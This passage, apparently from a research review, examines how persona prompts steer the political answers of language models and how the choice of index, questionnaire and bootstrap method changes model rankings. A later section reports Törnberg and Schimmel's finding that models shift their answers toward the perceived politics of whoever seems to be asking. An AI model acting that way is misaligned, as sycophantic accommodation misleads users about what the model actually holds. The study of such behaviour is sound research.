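The right-wing authoritarian persona moved all seven models to the traditional side of the society axis, with scores of 20.4 to 39.0. Under the other three personas, every model stayed on the progressive side, above 60. The models may have inferred that a right-wing authoritarian is probably also a traditionalist. That is a reasonable guess about people, but the prompt didn't specify it. Researchers could check how much of the pattern comes instead from propositions shared between axes by rescoring the published answers on the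 society axis, using only propositions that carry no weight on economics or government.

Free text, scored without a questionnaire of shared propositions, gives some independent evidence that models bundle political views. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models to write statements for personas that combined a demographic group with an opinion. On average, 92.5 percent of the statements supported the opinion when it was typical of the persona's political group, but only 75.9 percent did when it was unusual for the group, such as a liberal wanting higher military spending. The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical view even when explicitly told to take the other side.

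### Separating side effects from miscalibration

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Trenton Chang and colleagues, offers a way to measure this kind of movement. It looks at requests to rewrite a text, for example to make it harder to read and slightly longer. Four formulas score each text from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. The original text, the requested result and the model's actual result are then three points in a four-dimensional space.

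The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the requested and actual results. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. *Orthogonality* is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text moved. It measures side effects, and a score of 0 means there were none.

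The same arithmetic works for political axes. Suppose a user wants a model to move 30 points to the right on the economic axis and stay where it is on the social axis. The model moves 24 points to the right and 18 points toward tradition. It falls 6 points short of the requested 30, so miscalibration is 6/30, or 0.2. Its total movement is √(24² + 18²), or 30 points. Since 18 of those points are at right angles to the request, orthogonality is 18/30, or 0.6. The steering error is √(6² + 18²), or about 19 points. If we measured only the economic axis, this result would count as a success with a small shortfall.

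On 2,048 rewriting requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked results at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so the text typically moved in a direction about 46 degrees off the requested one. Movement in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.9. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had only slightly fewer side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version.

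Models also had more trouble with unusual combinations. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when asked to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions. The models in Bućan and colleagues' study had similar difficulty reaching the left-traditional and right-progressive corners. Separate formulas measured reading difficulty and formality, so shared questionnaire items can't explain the higher error when they were changed in opposite directions.

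Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the task with two attributes. When they rewarded only accuracy in the requested direction, average miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.542, but orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.366. A single-axis index would have shown the first change but not the second. Rewarding low total steering error worked much better, reducing miscalibration to 0.294 and leaving orthogonality almost unchanged at 0.160. Orthogonality started low partly because the untrained model returned the text unaltered in 13 percent of cases, which produces no side effects.

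These measures are difficult to apply to persona prompts because "answer as a committed conservative" doesn't specify a target score or which other views should stay the same. Without a target, miscalibration is undefined. Orthogonality requires only a direction, so an auditor could calculate it by dividing the movement on the other axes by the total movement. The auditor should interpret it alongside the size of the shift, since random variation on the other axes can make it large when the model has barely moved.

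### Forced choice and free text

Most indices in use rely on answers from a fixed list. Bernardelle and colleagues allowed only four answers to each proposition, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A model that would have written "it depends" under some persona had to agree or disagree. They acknowledge that the positions they report are forced selections and depend partly on this restriction.

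Comparing only the answers a model chooses may exaggerate differences. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from six models, some under personas. Personas changed the chosen answers substantially, but an analysis of recurring political arguments in the models' open-ended responses found more in common between them than the chosen answers suggested. A persona may therefore change the answer a model chooses more than the arguments it gives.

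Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the effects of personas on eight open-weight models in two formats. The first was standard questionnaires on personality and values. The second was 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had used ratings by 681 people to link these replies to particular traits and values. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers in ways that resembled differences between real groups of people, but did not shift the reply probabilities in this way.

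Song and colleagues attribute the gap between the formats partly to how obvious questionnaire items are. A model can easily identify which trait an item measures and answer accordingly, whereas a request for advice contains fewer clues. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the models answered less consistently. The same could happen with a political persona, since it is obvious how a socialist should answer a proposition about taxes.

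The study is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that political steerability disappears outside questionnaires. Its personas described demographic groups, not ideologies, and a long political portrait gives a model much more information. The study also measured the probability of fixed replies instead of having the models write their own. That probability depends on a reply's style and length as well as the values it expresses, which could hide a modest effect of the persona.

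Directly scoring free text requires a judge. Liu, Diab and Fried had their models write 50 statements for each persona. They showed GPT-4 each statement with the target opinion and its opposite, and asked which the statement was more likely to support. Their steerability score is the percentage of statements that support the target opinion. On 1,200 statements, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human raters, with an F1 score of 96.3 percent and a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because most statements supported the target. Many disagreements were over statements that mentioned both sides or had little to do with the opinion.

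They also compared these scores with the models' default answers to the corresponding multiple-choice questions. Models were easier to steer toward the side they had chosen by default in only 51.5 percent of cases, which is about chance. Default answers explained less than 2 percent of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

This result shows that a model's default answer to a survey question does little to predict how well it can write in support of either side. It leaves open whether shifts on a questionnaire predict shifts in free text, because the models answered the multiple-choice questions without a persona. Many steerability scores were also close to 100 percent, which left little variation to predict. The score has no baseline, so a model that would have supported the target opinion without the persona still gets a full score.

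Miehling and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers partly to avoid a judge model's biases, but they acknowledge that such answers may poorly approximate how a model behaves. Their ranking check with GPT-4o supports the index only weakly, since it covered a few answers that one model gave to one question.

Agreement between models can mislead. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared questionnaire answers from 25 unsteered models with ratings of 2,500 samples of their open-ended writing, made by 151 people and a group of judge models. The correlation between the questionnaire answers and the human ratings averaged only 0.09. For responsiveness, one of the five traits, the correlation was 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A study that used only judge models would have concluded that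 the questionnaire measured responsiveness fairly well. Liu, Diab and Fried's comparison with human raters is therefore an important part of their method.

A weak effect in free text can also be hard to interpret. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model's personality by changing its activations and found little visible change in its open-ended answers. The prompts included factual questions, such as one about the primary colours, which give little opportunity to express personality. The paper notes that the situation described in a prompt may override the steering, or the effect may be too subtle to see by inspection.

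None of these studies calculates the same index for the same political persona prompts on both a questionnaire and a free-text test. This would be fairly easy to do with Bućan and colleagues' materials. A researcher could ask each model for a paragraph on every proposition, with and without the personas, and have a judge who doesn't know which persona was used assign each paragraph one of the five answer labels. People would need to check a sample of the labels. If the shifts in free text were half as large as on the questionnaire for every model, the questionnaire would exaggerate steerability but still rank the models correctly. If the reduction differed between models, the ranking could also change.

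## How the choice of index changes the ranking of models

Suppose three models take the same questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100. Each answers it without a persona, then with a prompt meant to push its score to 100, and then with one meant to push it to 0.

| Model | Baseline | Score steered up | Score steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 95 | 10 |
| C | 75 | 98 | 40 |

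Which model is the most steerable? Each of the three comes first on at least one index.

| Index | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement toward 100 | 60 | 45 | 23 | A, B, C |
| Headroom share toward 100 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 | C, B, A |
| Remaining distance to 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Span | 75 | 85 | 58 | B, A, C |

Model A ranks first by displacement because the prompt changed its answers the most. A platform needs this ranking if it wants to know how much a new system prompt will change what its users see. The range-scaled index gives the same order because it divides every shift by the same 100 points.

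Remaining distance ranks C first because C ends up nearest the pole. This index suits a user who wants an assistant to argue one side fully and doesn't care how it answers anyone else. Headroom share, the fraction of the available room that the prompt used, also ranks C first, and it suits a researcher who wants to compare how readily models respond. Span, the gap between the two steered scores, ranks B first. An auditor can use it to see how differently the same model will answer two users with opposite prompts.

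Headroom share and remaining distance can rank models differently. A fourth model that went from 90 to 94 would be 6 points from the pole, closer than A, but its headroom share of 0.4 would be the lowest of the four.

The ranking also depends on the direction of steering. When prompts push scores toward 0, the headroom shares are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.47 for C, so C drops from first place to last. A claim that one model is more steerable than another therefore needs to specify both the index and the direction.

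Displacement, headroom share and remaining distance always rank two models the same way if the models have the same baseline. If the baselines differ, a model can move further than another and still end up further from the pole, because its lead in displacement is smaller than its extra headroom. A moved 15 points further than B but started 30 points further away, so it ended 15 points further from the pole. The same arithmetic applies to one model steered in two directions.

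### Which direction is easier?

Bućan and colleagues found such a reversal among the seven commercial models they tested. The table gives their averages for the most extreme persona in each direction.

| Persona | Displacement | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

The right-wing persona moved the models further than the left-wing one, but the left-wing persona brought them closer to its pole. In the other pair, the authoritarian persona both moved the models further and brought them closer to its pole.

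The displacement column measures distance on two axes, economic and society, while the remaining distance column uses only the economic axis for the first two personas and only the society axis for the others. If a right-wing persona also makes a model more traditional, both changes increase its displacement.

Bućan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is geometric. Most of the models start on the left and all start on the progressive side, so rightward and authoritarian prompts have more room to move their scores. On this view, a finding that models are "more steerable toward the right" may only reflect their starting positions.

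The published averages can be used to test the geometric explanation on the economic axis, although they don't include the average baseline. High scores on this axis are left-wing, so the remaining distances imply steered averages of 92.15 and 11.48. A two-axis displacement can't be smaller than the shift on either axis, so the models moved at most 37.76 points left and 51.97 points right. The average baseline must therefore lie between 54.4 and 63.5. For any baseline in that range, the left-wing persona moved the models 79 to 83 percent of the way to the left end of the axis, and the right-wing persona moved them 79 to 82 percent of the way to the right end. These shares are similar, so the geometric explanation fits the economic results very well.

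Correcting for headroom works less well on the government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100 and which the libertarian and authoritarian personas address most directly. The average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered the score by 49.9 points, about 89 percent of the distance to 0, and the libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points, about 67 percent of the distance to 100. Bućan and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from the published means, but they show that an asymmetry remains after the correction.

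Unequal room explains less than half of the gap between the two shifts. If both personas had used the same share of their room and the span had stayed the same, the shifts would have been 44.4 and 34.8 points, a gap of 9.5 instead of the actual 20.6. The published baseline is rounded, but it would have to be about 63 for the two shares to be equal. The headroom share probably didn't create the difference either, because if prompts act on the odds of an answer, the formula favours the direction with less room, which here is liberty.

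Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the government shifts are unequal, but say the asymmetry is in magnitude, not compliance, because every persona moved the models in the intended direction. By that standard, a model that moved 50 points toward authority and one point toward liberty would be equally compliant in both directions, which few auditors would accept.

The remaining asymmetry doesn't show that the models lean toward authority. Each persona has only one text, and the authoritarian one may be more forceful. The questionnaire could also cause the asymmetry if some answers a radical libertarian would give don't count toward liberty.

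### Does the baseline matter in other studies?

In a result from Debevc and colleagues, all three scores are on the economic axis of the Political Compass, which avoids the problem of mixed axes. Google's gemma-3-12b-it had a baseline of −2.73, reached +6.94 under a laissez-faire persona and fell to −7.42 under a Marxist one. Its score moved about twice as far right as left (9.67 points against 4.69) but finished slightly closer to the left pole (2.58 points away against 3.06). The shifts covered 76 percent of the distance from the baseline to the right pole and 65 percent of the distance to the left pole. By the same calculation as before, the difference between these two distances again accounts for most of the difference between the shifts, nearly four fifths of it.

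*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports results from a values questionnaire given to models with and without steering through their activations. The higher a model's baseline score on a value, measured without steering, the less steering raised it (correlation −0.66). The paper interprets this as a ceiling effect, which is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the shift is calculated by subtracting the baseline from the steered score. If the steered scores were unrelated to the baselines and varied just as much, the correlation would be −0.71 even without a ceiling.

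Dividing by the headroom doesn't always remove the effect of the baseline. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave language models 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a kidney transplant decision in which one patient is the doctor's close friend. They steered each model with a description of a character who recognises both competing values but puts one first. Their scale runs from 0, if the model always sides with one value, to 1, if it always sides with the other. They measured steerability toward a value as a headroom share.

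Lee and colleagues found that models with a strong preference for one value were harder to steer toward the opposing one, and concluded that an inherent preference hinders steering. The rank correlation was −0.24 across all ten models analyzed, and stronger within the Qwen (−0.63) and Llama (−0.55) families. It was not significant for the Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 families.

This may be right, but the index could produce the same pattern on its own. If prompts act on the odds, a model that strongly prefers the opposing value gets a low headroom share even when the prompt shifts its log-odds as much as any other model's. Repeating the analysis with shifts in log-odds would help distinguish resistance from an effect of the formula.

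### Displacement and coverage in seven commercial models

Bućan and colleagues also provide two ways to rank their models, either by average displacement under the twelve main personas or by how much of a two-axis plane they cover in the two pilots with compound personas.

| Model | Mean displacement (points) | Coverage, economics and government | Coverage, economics and society |
|---|---|---|---|
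| Kimi K2 | 33.32 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.28 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.41 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.17 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 28.75 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.49 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.04 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

In the first pilot, Grok ranks fifth by displacement but second by coverage. Claude's scores moved slightly further than Grok's on average, but Grok's covered more than twice as much of the plane.

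Displacement uses the economic and society axes, so the second pilot gives the fairer comparison. On those axes, Grok rises to first place. The rank correlation between displacement and coverage is 0.54, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Without Grok, the correlation is 0.89, so Grok causes most of the disagreement.

Grok's baseline alone doesn't seem to explain this. It is the only one of the seven to the right of centre on economics, and it is fairly close to the middle of the plane (45.8 on economics and 59.1 on society). A central baseline tends to lower the average distance to positions spread around it, while coverage doesn't depend on the baseline. But Qwen's baseline answers are mostly neutral, so it must also start near the centre, and it ranks second by displacement.

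The prompts are a more likely explanation. Displacement averages over moderate, intermediate and extreme personas that each address one axis, whereas coverage comes from four extreme personas that each address two. Grok may respond better to the two-axis personas. The second pilot offers some support for this explanation, because Bućan and colleagues also published how far each model ended from the corners the personas aimed at. Averaged over the four corners, this distance ranges from 30 points for Grok to 49 for DeepSeek and ranks all seven models in the same order as coverage. So changing the index while keeping the same prompts did not change the ranking. A further test would be to calculate displacement for the two-axis personas from the published raw answers.

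The ranking can also change with the axis under the same index. Kimi and Qwen have the two highest displacements on each of the four axes, but Gemini, sixth overall, is third on economics, where it moved 22.1 points, compared with only 12.3 on society. Across the seven models, displacement on economics is only loosely correlated with displacement on society (0.54, not significant with so few models).

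### Rankings of open-weight models

The rankings of the seven open-weight models of Bernardelle and colleagues differ even more between indices. The first two columns below rank the models by coverage and average distance, using their answers under 200,000 persona descriptions without political labels. Coverage here is the share of grid cells reached, and average distance is the distance from the centre of the scores. The last two columns rank the models by the economic shift that the label "right-authoritarian" produced, first in compass points and then as Cohen's *d*, the shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

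| Model | Coverage | Average distance | Economic shift | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Mistral has the widest average spread of all the models and the smallest response to the label. The rank correlation between average spread and response to the label is −0.11, so the two are practically unrelated. Coverage predicts the economic shift better, with a correlation of 0.75.

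This makes sense if the measures describe different abilities. A model can vary its answers between characters without understanding what "right-authoritarian" means for a question about taxes. Some of Mistral's spread may not be a response to the characters, because its scores also changed a lot with prompt changes that shouldn't matter. For example, reordering the answer options moved its average position by 1.23 points, compared with 0.09 for Llama-3.1-70B.

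Cohen's *d* changes the order because, for a given shift in points, it is higher when a model's scores vary less. On the social axis, the label moved Llama-3.1-70B by 7.18 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 6.88, but Qwen has the higher *d*, 5.71 to 4.32, because its scores varied less from persona to persona. The shift in points is the better guide to how far an average user's answers will move. The larger *d* means Qwen's scores with and without the label overlap less.

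A compass score also combines two measures that Debevc and colleagues report separately: the share of propositions on which a model's most probable answer falls on the side its persona calls for, and the share on which that answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". These measures can rank models differently. Under the authoritarian-left persona, gemma-3-12b-it chose the left-wing side on 84 percent of the economic propositions and Qwen3-14B on 77 percent, but Qwen gave a strong answer on 90 percent of them and Gemma on only 71 percent. Similarly, some of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested looked far more steerable when measured by most probable answer than by mean probability.

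The ranking can also depend on how an index combines the two directions. Lee and colleagues report both the total of the two headroom shares and the difference between them, so a model with shares of 0.7 and 0.8 has a total of 1.5 and a difference of 0.1. In five pairs of smaller and larger models from the same families, the larger models had higher totals and the smaller ones had larger differences. Ranking by total can still give a different order from ranking by evenness. Of the three invented models at the start of this section, B has the highest total (1.70), but A is perfectly even, with 0.75 in both directions.

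### How certain is a model's rank?

Kimi leads Qwen by only 0.04 points of displacement in the study by Bućan and colleagues, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. It is harder to tell which of the larger gaps reflect real differences.

Bućan and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for each model by resampling its twelve persona displacements with replacement 5,000 times. The intervals are wide, and those of neighbouring models overlap substantially, as one would expect with such different personas. The averages for the four extreme personas alone range from 25.5 to 52 points, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the displacements within each model vary by that much, the mean of twelve has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 95 percent interval extends almost 7 points in each direction, while the first and last models are only 9.3 points apart.

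For this reason, Bućan and colleagues sort the models into two tiers rather than claim an exact order. Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5 are in the upper tier and the other four are in the lower. This is a weaker claim because it leaves the order within each tier open, and it can hold even if the order of every two neighbouring models is uncertain.

The boundary between tiers also needs evidence. Bućan and colleagues draw it between GPT-5 and Claude, which are 2.24 points apart, but the gaps between Grok and Gemini (2.26) and between Gemini and DeepSeek (2.45) are slightly larger. They also report a Mann-Whitney test of the difference between the tiers, with a p-value of 0.029, and note that they chose the groups after seeing the results. Because of that choice, the p-value is not evidence for the boundary. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, and the test gives the top three a p-value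 of 1/35, or 0.029, whatever the scores are, even if they are random.

Coverage divides the models into two groups more convincingly than displacement does. In the first pilot, four models cover at least 30.9 percent of the plane and the other three cover at most 15.3 percent. In the second, the same four cover at least 23.2 percent and the same three at most 12.7 percent. In both pilots, the gap between the groups is larger than any gap within them. Grok is in the upper group by coverage but in the lower tier by displacement, so even a model's tier depends on the measure.

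Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally steerable. Suppose three personas move one model by 10, 30 and 50 points and another by 8, 28 and 48. The bootstrap intervals for the average shifts run from 10 to 50 and from 8 to 48, so they overlap almost completely. But the first model moves two points further under every persona, so its average is two points higher in every redraw that uses the same personas for both models. Most of the uncertainty in each average comes from the choice of personas, which the models share.

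The appropriate method is a paired bootstrap. The researcher resamples the personas with replacement, using the same sample for every model, then recalculates the index and ranks the models. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher reports how often each model beats each of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two models varies from persona to persona with a standard deviation of 6 points. With twelve personas, the mean difference has a standard error of 1.7 points. GPT-5 would then beat Claude in about 90 percent of redraws, Kimi would beat Qwen in about 51 percent, and Kimi would beat DeepSeek in practically all of them. When the personas cover four ideological directions, it is better to resample within each direction so that no redraw leaves one out by chance.

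A bootstrap can only capture uncertainty from things that the study varied. Bernardelle and colleagues used so many personas that their intervals for Cohen's *d* extend only about 0.01 on each side. On the economic axis, these intervals clearly separate Llama-3.1-8B (*d* = 2.99) from Llama-3.1-70B (*d* = 2.88), but the larger model leads by 0.15 when the shift is measured in compass points. When they rephrased the prompt for the unlabelled personas, the average economic scores of these two models moved by 0.52 and 0.40 points. Some of that movement would cancel out of a shift, because rephrasing affects the scores both with and without the label, but a lead of 0.15 could easily disappear. The 2.7-point gap on the economic axis between the four most responsive models and the other three is much less likely to disappear.

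When it is unclear which index to use, a report should show how closely the rankings from different indices agree. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) ranks steering methods, not models, by how much they damage a model's other abilities, and reports the rank correlation between every pair of damage measures. The measures agreed only partly for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and generally better for one with 9 billion. The rate at which a model wrongly refuses harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the other measures, which an average over all of them would have hidden.

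A study of steerability could publish the same kind of table for displacement, headroom share, remaining distance and span. If it covers few models, the correlations are imprecise, so it should also list the pairs that change order, which is more informative. For seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the 0.54 between displacement and coverage is compatible with no relationship. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, six of the 21 pairs of models change order between displacement and coverage on the economic-society plane. Four of the six involve Grok, one is the near-tie between Kimi and Qwen, and the last is Claude and Gemini, whose coverage differs by only 1.4 percentage points.

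## Comparing scores from different questionnaires

Suppose one model gets a range-scaled index of 0.4 on the Political Compass and another gets 0.4 on the persona statements of Miehling and colleagues. Each model's score moved 40 percent of the way across its scale, but the two scales may not cover the same political distance. That distance depends on how extreme the questions are, what the poles stand for, which answers the format allows and how the scoring rule weights them.

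### Extreme and mild questions

Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions about moderate proposals, such as a small cut in income tax. A model gives the conservative answer to three of them at baseline and to seven under a conservative persona prompt. A researcher then adds ten extreme questions, such as whether the government should abolish all taxes, and the model gives the conservative answer to none of them, with or without the prompt. The researcher could instead add ten mild questions, such as whether people should be free to own a shop, and the model would give the answer that counts as conservative every time.

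| Questionnaire | Baseline | Steered | Range-scaled index | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten moderate questions | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| With ten extreme questions added | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| With ten mild questions added | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The model's views and its response to the prompt are the same in all three rows. Both kinds of added question halve the range-scaled index, because they lengthen the scale without adding any movement. The mild questions do not change the headroom share, since the model already answers them in the target direction, but the extreme ones lower it by adding room that the model does not use.

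The mix of questions can also change a ranking. Suppose a second model switches three of the moderate answers and three of the extreme ones. It scores 0.3 on both versions of the questionnaire, which puts it behind the first model's 0.4 on the short version but ahead of its 0.2 on the long version with extreme questions. The short version is better for predicting how a prompt changes answers to everyday political questions, and the long one is better for finding out whether a prompt can make a model endorse radical positions.

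### What the poles stand for

In the baselines that Miehling and colleagues published, all six models score above 0.5 on both "politically-liberal" and "politically-conservative". Each model's two scores add up to between 1.43 and 1.63, whereas they would add up to 1 if they measured opposite ends of a single axis. Phi-3-mini has the highest conservative score of the six, 0.668, and a liberal score of 0.962.

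Moving away from one of these poles therefore doesn't necessarily mean moving toward the other. If a prompt against liberalism lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's liberal score from 0.990 to 0.5, the index γ⁻ would be 0.5. The model might have become more conservative or more socialist, or it might have stopped describing itself in political terms. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, by contrast, a shift of half the scale to the right has to come from answers scored as more right-wing.

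Debevc and colleagues point out that the compass's centre is not tied to the average opinion of any public, and that the parties may now agree on questions that divided them in 2001. Other studies use a group of people, such as Democrats, as the pole, and a model's score can go past the group's.

### Answer formats and weights

The answer format alone can double a steerability index. For example, a model might have no view on a set of questions at baseline and mildly agree with all of them under a persona prompt. With five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", it moves from "neutral" to "agree", which is one step out of four, so the index is 0.25. With only "yes" and "no", it must answer one or the other at baseline. If half of its baseline answers are "no", the prompt changes them all to "yes", and the index is 0.5.

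Scores also depend on how each questionnaire weights its answers. In the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, one fully reversed answer adds about 0.06 on average to a range-scaled index on the economic axis but only 0.02 on the social axis. One proposition, on restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, has no weight, so a persona prompt could reverse that answer without changing the score.

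Even two studies that use the Political Compass may not use the same instrument. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) scored all the test's propositions on one left-right scale with equal weights. They counted the monopolies proposition as left-wing and classed six others, including one about astrology, as non-political. But according to a reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, those six do count toward the official score.

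### Six models on three instruments

Törnberg and Schimmel mainly tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, they gave six models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing survey of Americans. They then repeated the first two questionnaires and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, varying only a sentence about the asker. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

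Without such a sentence, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their averages ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on the compass, which is scored from −2 to +2, and from −0.70 to −0.18 on the Typology, which is scored from −1 to +1. On the full set of panel questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 57 to 63 percent of the time.

The conservative version of the added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". On the 500 divisive panel questions, it cut the share of answers closer to Democrats from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. On the compass, it moved five of the six models past the midpoint, all except GPT-4o. Törnberg and Schimmel report only baselines for the Typology, but they give compass scores before and after the added sentence for four models. The table compares these scores with the panel results. The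 panel column shows how much the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and those of Democrats increased, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Compass, default | Compass, conservative asker | Compass shift as share of scale | Panel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | 0.50 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | 0.45 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | 0.39 | 0.217 |
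| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | 0.16 | 0.089 |

The two questionnaires rank the models in partly the same order. DeepSeek-R1 comes first on both, tied with GPT-5 on the panel, and GPT-4o comes last on both. But Gemini moved further than GPT-5 on the compass and only half as far on the panel questions. The panel gap is reliable, because it barely changed in three further runs. The compass gap of 0.27 points is less certain. Random sampling is unlikely to have caused it, since repeating the default condition moved these models' scores by only about 0.1 or less, but a different set of 62 propositions might have reversed it.

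The two instruments differ in more than their units, because no single conversion factor turns every panel shift into a compass shift. The compass shift is about 1.7 times the panel shift for GPT-4o, 1.8 times for GPT-5, 2.3 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.3 times for Gemini. Some of this variation may come from the index rather than the questions, since one column measures a signed shift along a scale and the other measures an increase in distance from a group.

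Song and colleagues compared how demographic personas affected models' scores on different tests of personal values. They counted how often at least six of seven models moved in the same direction when given the same persona. This happened for 36 percent of the combinations of persona and value on a 40-item questionnaire, 31 percent on its 21-item version and 17.5 percent on the test that used replies to real requests. If every model moved up or down at random, the figure would be 12.5 percent. Persona effects therefore look moderately consistent across models on one test but barely more consistent than chance on another.

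### Which asker the baseline assumes

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, describing the asker as progressive shifted a model's answers far less than describing the asker as conservative. The average shift toward the asker's party on the panel questions, measured in Wasserstein distance, was 0.010 for the progressive and 0.081 for the conservative, about eight times as large. They also report this asymmetry in the share of questions on which a model is closer to Democrats, which rose only from 70–77 to 85–93 percent when the asker was described as progressive.

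On that second measure, unequal room to move in each direction could explain nearly all of the asymmetry. Using the midpoint of each published range, the progressive sentence moved the score 50 to 60 percent of the way to 100, and the conservative sentence moved it about 60 percent of the way to zero. Correcting for unequal room is harder with the Wasserstein distance, because a model that always gives one answer can never fully match a group whose members disagree.

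Törnberg and Schimmel favour another explanation, that the default prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan panel questions. The models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time under the default prompt, 87 percent with a progressive asker and 19 percent with a conservative one. The models also described the likely asker, and 94 percent of their 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. However, they placed this person at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre.

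Models that leaned further left at baseline also moved further right when a sentence added to the prompt identified the asker as conservative (correlation 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that models accommodate the asker instead of holding a fixed ideology. The evidence is weak because it covers only six models, a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and any error in the baseline score also affects the measured shift. A model could also read the added sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

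A baseline is the score for one implied asker. In a small follow-up with three ordinary askers (a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American"), the average distance from Democrats changed by at most 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. Some individual models changed more than the average. GPT-5's distance was 0.172 under the default prompt and 0.315 with the ordinary American. The conservative asker raised it to 0.816, a displacement of 0.644 from the default baseline but 0.501 from the ordinary American baseline.

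An auditor can deal with this by collecting the baseline under several everyday askers and reporting the range of displacements, or by using the span, which needs no baseline. The baseline may also shift between questionnaires for reasons unrelated to their questions. In 91 percent of their descriptions, the models cited the multiple-choice format as the clue to who was asking, so a questionnaire in another format may suggest a different asker.

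### Two results about variance

Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how much the choice of model affects scores. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three public tests, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8values, ten times each. Differences between models accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the axis. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, differences between models accounted for 2.5 percent on the economic axis and 0.7 percent on the society axis.

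Both results are shares of a total, a quantity that statisticians write as η²:

η² = variance between the group averages / total variance

The total variation in scores includes only variation from the factors the researchers chose to vary. Sakhawat and colleagues used identical prompts in all ten runs, which differed only through random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so sampling noise was the only source of variation besides the differences between models. Bućan and colleagues incorrectly write that this study varied the wording of the instrument. In their own study, they added twelve personas written to span the political range.

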